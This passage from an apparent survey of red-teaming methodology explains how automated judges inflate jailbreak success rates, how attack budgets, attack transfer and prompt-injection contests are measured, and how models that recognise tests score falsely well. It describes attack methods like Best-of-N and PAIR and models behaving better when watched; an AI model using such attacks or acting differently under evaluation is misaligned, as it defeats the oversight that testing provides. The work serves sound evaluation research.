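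All these comparisons use human judgments as the standard, but the judges don't always answer the same question. Souly and colleagues asked how useful a response would be to an attacker. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A useless response that showed this intent could therefore pass by the first standard and fail by the second, so comparing the two studies' accuracy figures directly is risky.

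### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

A judge with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the failures that a search reports. Suppose a judge misreads 1% of the assistant's correct refusals as payments. If the assistant refuses correctly 100 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a search that stops at the first reported failure will usually stop at a false alarm.

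Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged. In their main test, with one attempt per request, none of the three judges had found a success. After 100 attempts, the phrase search counted a success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Repetition exposed some real failures, but the phrase search counted more than twice as many as the researcher did.

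Optimisation makes this worse because the search learns from the judge's scores. Suppose the shop's tester rewards a search whenever the assistant's reply contains "I've issued your refund". The search may find that asking for an example of a polite confirmation email produces this phrase. The judge then records a failure even though the assistant has issued no refund, and the search generates more requests for sample emails.

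In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) saw something similar when they searched for prompts that would make a version of GPT-3 say obviously false things. They trained classifiers on three sets of labels and used each kind as the judge in a separate search.

| Source of the labels | Outputs classed as false before the search | After the search | What the outputs were like |
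|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 74% | often garbled, sometimes political misinformation |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | violent or toxic text, or code-like nonsense |
| An existing collection of true and false statements | 61% | 95% | violent or toxic text, or code-like nonsense |

The search with the highest score found text that the classifier happened to classify as false, but no apparent tendency towards falsehood. Human labels helped, but classifiers trained on them still recognised only 44% of the false statements that Casper and colleagues had held back from training. The labelled examples also contained almost nothing about politics, which became the search's main subject.

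In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people's ratings of harm stayed roughly level as the attacks continued to optimise. One attack, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a prompt, collects up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported failures that are real. For example, a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 25% would give a corrected rate of 20%.

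This correction is rough because a request can have several flagged responses, and only one of them has to be a real failure for the request to count. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using different judges to guide the search and to produce the final count. This prevents the search from optimizing directly against the final judge, but two judges with the same weaknesses will still accept the same false alarms. For payments, the shop can avoid this problem by rewarding the search only when the ledger changes.

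### 312 apparent failures, 19 confirmed

Moshood and colleagues checked both the cases and the responses in their study of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their method, LEST, starts from the safety claims in a system card, the document where a developer describes a model's behavior and test results.

They first extracted 178 statements from the two system cards, and three of the researchers decided that 56 were claims about the model. Only 29 of those claims could be tested with prompts. Of the 27 others, 18 concerned internal behaviour or a testing process that outsiders couldn't reproduce, six concerned one component on its own, such as a filter, and three were claims that no prompt could clearly confirm or contradict.

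The researchers then searched 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, for prompts that tested each claim. These requests covered self-harm, violence and unfair treatment of groups. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 17 of the 29 claims but none for the other 12, even though the benchmark covered the same broad subjects.

A matching prompt still doesn't determine the expected behaviour. According to one system card, models will occasionally comply with requests for extreme misuse, so a model that answers such a request has behaved as described. The researchers decided that an answer would count against only 11 of the 29 claims, and their prompts covered nine of those.

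LEST varied the 97 requests with seven operators, sometimes applying several in a row. The table counts each edited prompt under the last operator applied to it.

| Operator | Edit | Apparent failures | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | a model rewrites the whole request | 95 | 8 |
| Word substitution | replaces words with close alternatives | 50 | 4 |
| Identity swap | replaces the group named with another, such as one religion with another | 100 | 3 |
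| Insertion | adds an adjective or adverb | 32 | 3 |
| Deletion | removes an adjective or adverb | 33 | 1 |
| First to third person | changes "I" to "a person" | 1 | 0 |
| Third to first person | changes "someone" to "I" | 1 | 0 |

After automatic filtering, 1,836 edited prompts remained, and Moshood and colleagues sent all of them to both models. Three classifiers voted on whether each response refused or complied. This produced 312 apparent failures, in which the model had refused the original request but most of the classifiers judged that it complied with an edited version.

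Three researchers then reviewed all 312. They first asked whether each edited prompt kept the original's harmful intent. If it did, or if they couldn't tell, they also asked whether the model had really complied.

| Result of the review | Cases |
|---|---|
| The edit had changed the harmful intent | 159 |
| The reviewers couldn't agree about the intent | 18 |
| The model hadn't really complied | 94 |
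| It was unclear whether the model had complied | 13 |
| The reviewers couldn't agree whether it had complied | 9 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

The precision of the automatic result was therefore 19/312, or 6.1%. Even if all 40 undecided cases were real failures, it would be only 19%.

In 3,417 of the runs with edited prompts, the model had refused the original request. Without human review, the researchers would have counted 312 of those runs, or 9.1%, as failures. The confirmed rate is 0.6%. The unreviewed results would also have made GPT-5.5 look clearly worse than Claude, with a failure rate of 11.5% against 7.0%. The confirmed counts are 11 for GPT-5.5 and 8 for Claude, too few to rank the models.

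A more accurate judge would have fixed only part of this problem. It would have removed the 94 responses that didn't comply, but it could have left in all 159 cases where the edit had made the question harmless, so that answering it wasn't a failure.

Invalid edits were much more common among the apparent failures than among the edited prompts in general. In a sample of 150 edited prompts, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the 312 apparent failures. The same thing can happen at the shop. Suppose a program edits 1,000 requests that the assistant should refuse, and 100 of the edits accidentally make the customer eligible for a refund. The assistant correctly pays 95 of those 100 customers and wrongly pays nine of the other 900. The tester sees 104 apparent failures, but only nine are real. A random sample of all the edits would show that about 90% were valid, but the tester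 couldn't use that figure to estimate how many of the 104 failures were real.

Repeating the test doesn't remove such errors, because a model will keep answering a question that has become harmless, and a classifier can keep misclassifying the same kind of answer. Moshood and colleagues ran each of the 312 apparent failures four more times, and the classifiers again recorded compliance about 80% of the time.

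The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims that the prompts covered and for which refusal was the right test, but at least one case is debatable. The original prompt asked for insults to use against an ethnic group, and the edited one asked, in slightly broken English, what insults would be used against a different group. Claude listed some and suggested that the list might help with education or content moderation. The reviewers counted this as a failure, though a reader could think the edit had turned a request for insults to use on people into a question about language.

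The real number of failures could also be higher than 19, because people reviewed only the runs that the classifiers flagged. If the classifiers missed a failure in 1% of the other 3,105 runs, there would be about 31 more failures.

Another study could easily get a precision very different from 6.1%, even with the same judge, because precision depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good responses. If a model fails 1% of 1,000 tests, the judge reports nine real failures and about 50 false alarms, a precision of 15%. If a weaker model fails 30%, the judge reports 270 real failures and 35 false alarms, a precision of 89%. Precision also depends on the operators. In LEST, identity swaps produced nearly a third of the apparent failures but only three confirmed ones. A tester who uses different operators, judges or models has to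 measure precision again.

### When judges agree

Agreement between judges, which testers often use as a sign that verdicts are reliable, can be high by chance when it is measured as a raw percentage. If two judges each mark 95% of responses as failures without reading them, they will still agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of verdicts on which the judges agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to its usual proportions of "fail" and "pass". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

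Suppose two judges review 200 responses from a weak refund assistant that gets almost everything wrong:

| | Judge B: fail | Judge B: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: fail | 181 | 9 |
| Judge A: pass | 9 | 1 |

The two judges agree on 182 of the 200 responses, so P_o is 0.91. Each judge marks 190 responses, or 95%, as failures. By chance, both would mark a response "fail" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time and "pass" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, so P_e is 0.905. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05.

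Now suppose the same judges review 200 responses from a better assistant. They agree that 91 fail and 91 pass, and disagree on the other 18. They still agree 91% of the time, but P_e falls to 0.5, so kappa rises to 0.82.

A kappa near zero doesn't prove that the judges are bad. In the first set, each judge passed only ten responses, which is little evidence of whether they could recognise a good one. That evidence isn't encouraging, because only one of the 19 responses passed by at least one judge was passed by both. Khandelwal points out that adversarial tests of a weak model are an extreme case of this problem. The tester should publish all four counts, and try the judges on a set with plenty of both passes and failures before relying on them.

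Kappa also can't show whether the judges are right, because two judges that make all the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

Human reviewers also disagree. Moshood and colleagues measured agreement using a version of kappa for three or more reviewers. It was 0.91 for deciding which statements were claims, but 0.56 for reviewing the apparent failures and 0.46 for deciding whether refusal was the right test of a claim. Human review is still the best check available for such cases, but a tester should report how often the reviewers disagreed and how many cases they left undecided.

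To reduce this effort, the shop's tester can first use programs to check the facts in each message and the payments in the ledger, then have people read every remaining apparent failure and a random sample of the passes. If they find no missed failures in 300 sampled passes, probably fewer than 1% of all passes are wrong.

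## What a generated test set can measure

Suppose people have reviewed the refund assistant's replies to 500 test cases and confirmed 50 failures. The assistant almost certainly gets far fewer than one in ten real customers' requests wrong, because the tester picked many of the test cases for being difficult.

### Failure rates in tests and in use

Say that 0.1% of the shop's real requests are borderline, such as a return on day 31 or a box with a small tear. The assistant gets 20% of these wrong and 0.01% of all other requests. If half the test cases are borderline and half are ordinary, the failure rate in the test is about 10%:

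0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 10.005%

The rate in use is about 0.03%:

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.01% = 0.02999%

The rate of wrong decisions in the test is more than 300 times the rate in use, although every verdict in the test is correct. The test is still useful for locating the problem, since two-thirds of the wrong decisions in use come from one request in a thousand.

The second calculation also shows how to correct the figure. The tester calculates a failure rate for each kind of request, multiplies it by that kind's share of real requests, and adds the results. The shares are hard to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 chats will contain one borderline request on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. If the true share is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the failure rate in use is 0.07%. A new shop has no chats to count, and the mix changes when customers return Christmas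 gifts or when fraudsters find a request that works.

Weighting also assumes that the tester's borderline cases are about as hard as the customers'. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Kaur, who works at a security firm's research lab, knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

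### What zero failures prove

The shop's 500 cases include 250 ordinary requests. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the tester will almost certainly see no failures among these 250, but would probably see none at 0.1% either. The chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If all 250 pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on fewer than 1.2% of such requests, a limit 40 times the true overall rate in the example.

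Detecting rarer failures takes many more test cases. Kaur calculates that a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 299 cases when the failure rate is 1%, 2,995 when it is 0.1%, and 29,956 when it is 0.01%.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a failure rate of 1%, and the old and new rates seem equally likely before the test. If the model then passes all 520 cases in a test the size of AdvBench, the chance that the rate is still 1% drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of the higher rate drops only to 44%, so the same test provides almost no evidence about the rarer fault. For very rare harms, Kaur therefore recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

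These calculations treat the cases as independent, but messages from one template tend to pass or fail together. A rough correction is to divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of messages per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 250 ordinary requests come from ten templates and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 74 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 1.2% to about 4%.

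A search that adapts to the model's replies can give stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to give as much evidence about whether a rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The campaign counts as one trial however many messages it sends, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

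The 90% figure is invented. A real tester has to measure the rate on a system known to have the fault. The shop could delete the 30-day limit from a copy of the assistant's instructions and run the same search on the copy. If the search misses the planted fault, finding no fault in the real assistant is weak evidence that it has none. The tester should also run the search on a version known to follow the rule, since a search that reports a fault in every system can't be used to distinguish good systems from bad ones.

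### Attempts and budgets

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so testers should report how many attempts they allowed along with the success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the second generated only one. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once, so the scores don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model with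 about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, but repetition alone seems to have come close to the best of those attacks.

An average rate can also hide how failures are spread across messages. Suppose two assistants each wrongly pay 1% of the time on average. The first has a 1% chance of paying on every message, while the second always pays on one message in 100 and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each message, the first will have paid at least once on about 63% of the messages and the second on 1%. The shop could fix the second assistant by finding the messages it fails on, but this wouldn't help with the first, which is equally likely to fail on any message.

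Whether a test counts prompts or responses matters for the same reason. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A customer receives a response, so the shop would want the rate per response.

Even with an equal budget, two models' measured failure rates aren't comparable if the judge makes different mistakes on each model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more of the first model's failures and raises more false alarms about the second.

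*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that agents would read. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. If attempts were independent, even a 0.5% rate would give a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. These rates are weak evidence of how often attacks happen in use, because the participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

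A count of failures can also exaggerate the number of faults. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks from another public contest against payment agents in a simulated bank. In 76,842 runs, the agents made 140 payments to recipients that the bank's policy didn't allow. All 140 came from attacks written in 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. The contest therefore produced closer to two dozen discoveries than 140. Uchibeke's company develops payment checks for agents, which gives it a commercial interest in the results, but a program counted the payments from the agents' tool calls.

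### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A test of 1,000 messages will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million, but some of the messages may come close to causing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near failures to predict what will happen with far more messages. They estimate each message's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour, and then study how the highest probability grows with the sample size.

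The method puts the probabilities on a scale where this growth should follow a straight line, fits a line through the ten highest, and extends it. This assumes that when a probability is written as 10^−*z*, *z* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. For example, the riskiest of 100 refund requests might have a 0.1% chance of a wrong payment (*z* = 3), and the riskiest of 1,000 a 1% chance (*z* = 2).

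| Number of messages | *z* | Chance of failure for the riskiest message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It holds under fairly general conditions but not always.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on generated questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would qualify if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with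 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than judging whole replies. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. The shop would also have to sample replies, and it would need thousands per message to measure a 0.1% chance of a wrong payment.

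The method also assumes that the test messages and the later ones come from the same source. The shop could sample its past chats, but it couldn't use messages a search had picked for being difficult. Fraudsters who change their approach after each refusal also break the assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase, so a forecast for billions of messages assumes that the line stays straight far beyond their data.

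### Coverage and diversity

Coverage is the share of categories on a stated list that the test cases reach. Some testers count a category as reached once it contains a test case, while Wei and colleagues counted it only once a prompt had exposed a failure. A coverage figure therefore needs to be reported with both the list and the rule for counting a category as reached.

Shannon evenness and Simpson's index, which Toh and colleagues used for Ruby Teaming, measure how evenly the cases are spread. If *p*_i is the share of cases in category *i*, and there are *K* categories:

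Shannon evenness = −Σ *p*_i ln *p*_i / ln *K*

Simpson's index = 1 − Σ *p*_i²

Both are highest when every category has the same number of cases. The shop might sort 100 cases into late returns, opened boxes, missing receipts and valid requests.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Late returns | 70 | 50 |
| Opened boxes | 10 | 50 |
| Missing receipts | 10 | 0 |
| Valid requests | 10 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
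| Shannon evenness | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Simpson's index | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Set B does slightly better on Simpson's index, even though an assistant that refused every customer would pass every test in it. If the tester calculated Shannon evenness over only the categories present (*K* = 2), set B would get a perfect 1. A diversity score can therefore improve when a tester drops a category.

None of the three measures detects near copies within a category. The average distance between texts does, with distance often calculated as 1 minus cosine similarity. But it probably increases more when a kettle replaces headphones than when a return moves from day 30 to day 31, so a tester who maximised it could end up with many products and few tests of the rule.

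Some developers judge variety by reading the attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), on OpenAI's automated red teamer, describes strong diversity based on such a reading. A reader can notice a repeated trick that the formulas miss, but another team can't easily compare its own attacks with that reader's impression. All of these approaches can also overlook a category that nobody thought to list. If the shop never considers customers returning gifts, a test set without them won't score lower on coverage.

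### Whether failures carry over to another model

A test set made from one model's failures is biased against that model. Suppose two assistants each fail on 10% of 1,000 messages, independently of each other. If the tester keeps only the 100 messages the first assistant failed on, the second will fail on about ten of them and look ten times as safe. To compare the two fairly, the tester should use all 1,000 messages.

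Real failures aren't independent, so the size of this bias depends on how often a case that defeats one model also defeats another. Uchibeke replayed 2,809 attacks on agents built on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When each agent received only the attacker's last message, ten attacks led to a forbidden payment, each on only one model. When each agent received all the attacker's messages, 73 attacks worked on at least one model, but none worked on more than five.

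Transfer can be much more common for other tasks. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) describes programming tasks whose extra requirements push a model towards insecure code. Some successful tasks put pressure on how the model implemented the code. Those found with DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on other models in only 5.0% to 15.8% of cases. Other tasks forced a trade-off, and those found with Gemini 3 Flash Preview worked on GPT-5.2 in 61.1% of cases. The comparison used only 33 shared cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

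*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) gives two reasons for such differences. Angell and colleagues tried 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models, drawing ten replies to each. An attack that worked more reliably on one model was more likely to work on another, and its reliability on the first predicted its success on the second more accurately when the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. This made attacks on the imitator transfer better to the original, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer.

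A general strategy seems to transfer more easily than a finished message. *SIR* (2026) reports that strategies learned from the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 raised attack success on two models the system hadn't seen, one of them outside the Claude family. Zymet and colleagues trained a selection policy in its exploiting setting against Llama 3 70B, then tested it on Mistral 7B. It achieved 98% of the success rate of a policy trained on Mistral itself. When the two models were swapped, the figure was only a little over half. Mistral is the weaker model, so the 98% may partly reflect how easy it is to attack.

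Dziemian and colleagues also report attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families. However, participants could adapt a successful attack for the next model, which may make transfer look more common than it would be if the text were unchanged.

Newer versions of a model can resist attacks that worked on older ones. GPT-Red's attacks, for example, succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. If the shop upgrades its assistant, it can start a new search from the strategies behind its saved failures.

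### Tests that the model recognises

When a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is too low. Suppose the model recognises 40% of the test conversations and never fails in those, but fails in 10% of the others. The measured rate will be 6%, although the rate on comparable real requests is 10%. Adding more cases of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 10%.

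Kaur considers a more extreme case, in which a model that infers it is being tested adopts one policy for the whole evaluation. The results then show only what that policy is, so thousands of passes may add little to the first few. Recognising the test can also make the check with a planted fault misleading. If the flawed copy behaves as it would outside a test but the real model recognises the test, the tester will overestimate how well the search works on the real model.

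The evidence on how much test recognition matters is incomplete. Anthropic's changes to Petri made Claude models less likely to say they were being tested, but a model can recognise a test without saying so, and may not behave differently even when it does say so. The shop could replay some real requests and compare the results with those from constructed requests that contain the same facts. If the assistant fails more often on the real requests, the constructed ones are a poor substitute, though the cause could be their wording rather than the assistant recognising a test.

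### How instructions steer the search

Testers mostly find the kinds of failure they were asked to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. They ranged from naming a single risk to asking for any bad behaviour, and from one line to several hundred words.

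Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment with language models as the testers. They rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version and improved them with PAIR, and the researchers tried the prompts on five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

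| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Instructions that named one specific harm worked best for psychological harm, but broad instructions worked best for physical harm and harm to autonomy. The general pattern also appeared with a proprietary frontier model as the attacker.

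The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than they look. Each of the five original texts either had examples or didn't, and likewise for definitions, so some other difference between the texts could explain the gaps. The average effects were moderate, although Feffer and colleagues say that instructions "strongly shape" results. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, which would raise a rate of 17% to about 20%. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds by 1.31. Human testers may also respond to instructions differently from the attacker model.

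More importantly, Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit what an exercise can cover. If the shop asks testers to get refunds for opened goods, it learns nothing about late returns from finding no failures on them. They therefore recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing the instructions along the 13 dimensions when the full text would help attackers.

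### "Security theater" and the case for red teaming

This work builds on a 2024 criticism by Feffer and Sinha, who examined six red-teaming exercises and the research literature and found no agreement on what red teaming should involve. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to a risk where harmful replies were easy to get, which left harder risks less explored. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. A US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but didn't specify who should do it, with what resources, or how they should report their findings.

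Feffer and Sinha concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people more than it protects them. They acknowledge that companies may use red teaming well privately. They also proposed questions for organisers to answer, such as which model version they are testing, what level of risk is acceptable, and who must fix the faults.

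One reply is that red teaming can find faults even when it can't show that none remain. Chouldechova and colleagues say it can serve as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how often it occurs. If the payment ledger shows that the assistant refunded opened headphones, the claim that it never makes such refunds is false, however unusual the message was and however many attempts it took. The shop can then start work on the fault.

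The reply is right about finding faults, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because Feffer and Sinha object to what people claim on the basis of red teaming. The statement "We red-teamed the assistant and fixed what we found" may be true and still give almost no information about how safe the assistant is. The shop could instead report 50 wrong decisions in 250 borderline requests and none in 250 ordinary ones, along with the number of attempts and the testers' instructions. Developers rarely give that much detail. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests.

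### Comparing retrieval, modification and construction

In the table, "measured" marks a result from a study, and "argument" marks a conclusion that follows from how the method works.

| | Retrieval | Modification | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Argument: high for the shop's own chats. Measured: Kaur found two public benchmarks far from ordinary messages. | Measured: Moshood and colleagues found 99 of 150 edited prompts clear enough. | Measured: Claude models often recognised Petri's scenarios as tests, and less often after Anthropic made them more realistic. |
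| Novelty | Argument: low, because somebody has already written the case. | Measured: Samvelyan and colleagues filled 97% of a grid by reusing old questions, against 90% by writing from scratch. | Measured: Rahn and colleagues found worse categories by searching than by random sampling. |
| Known expected behaviour | Argument: only if the record includes it and the rule hasn't changed. | Measured: 89% of a sample of Moshood and colleagues' edits kept the harmful intent. | Argument: a program can compute it from a template's slots. Measured: reviewers disputed 22 of 3,901 messages in *HateCheck*. |
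| Cost | Argument: low once someone has labelled the pool. | Measured: Moshood and colleagues reviewed 312 apparent failures to confirm 19. | Argument: high for the first case, low for each further one. |
| Coverage | Measured: Perez and colleagues found that 35 of 100 revealing phrases never appeared in a pool written by people. | Argument: limited to the neighbourhood of the seed cases. | Argument: complete for the combinations a tester lists, absent for the rest. |

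The measurements come from different models, tasks and years, so they can't show which method is best overall. Some also depend on factors other than the method. For example, the effort needed to check 312 apparent failures depends on the judge and the target model as well as the edits. A fair comparison would give each method the same target model, number of queries and hours of human review, then count the distinct failures that people confirmed.
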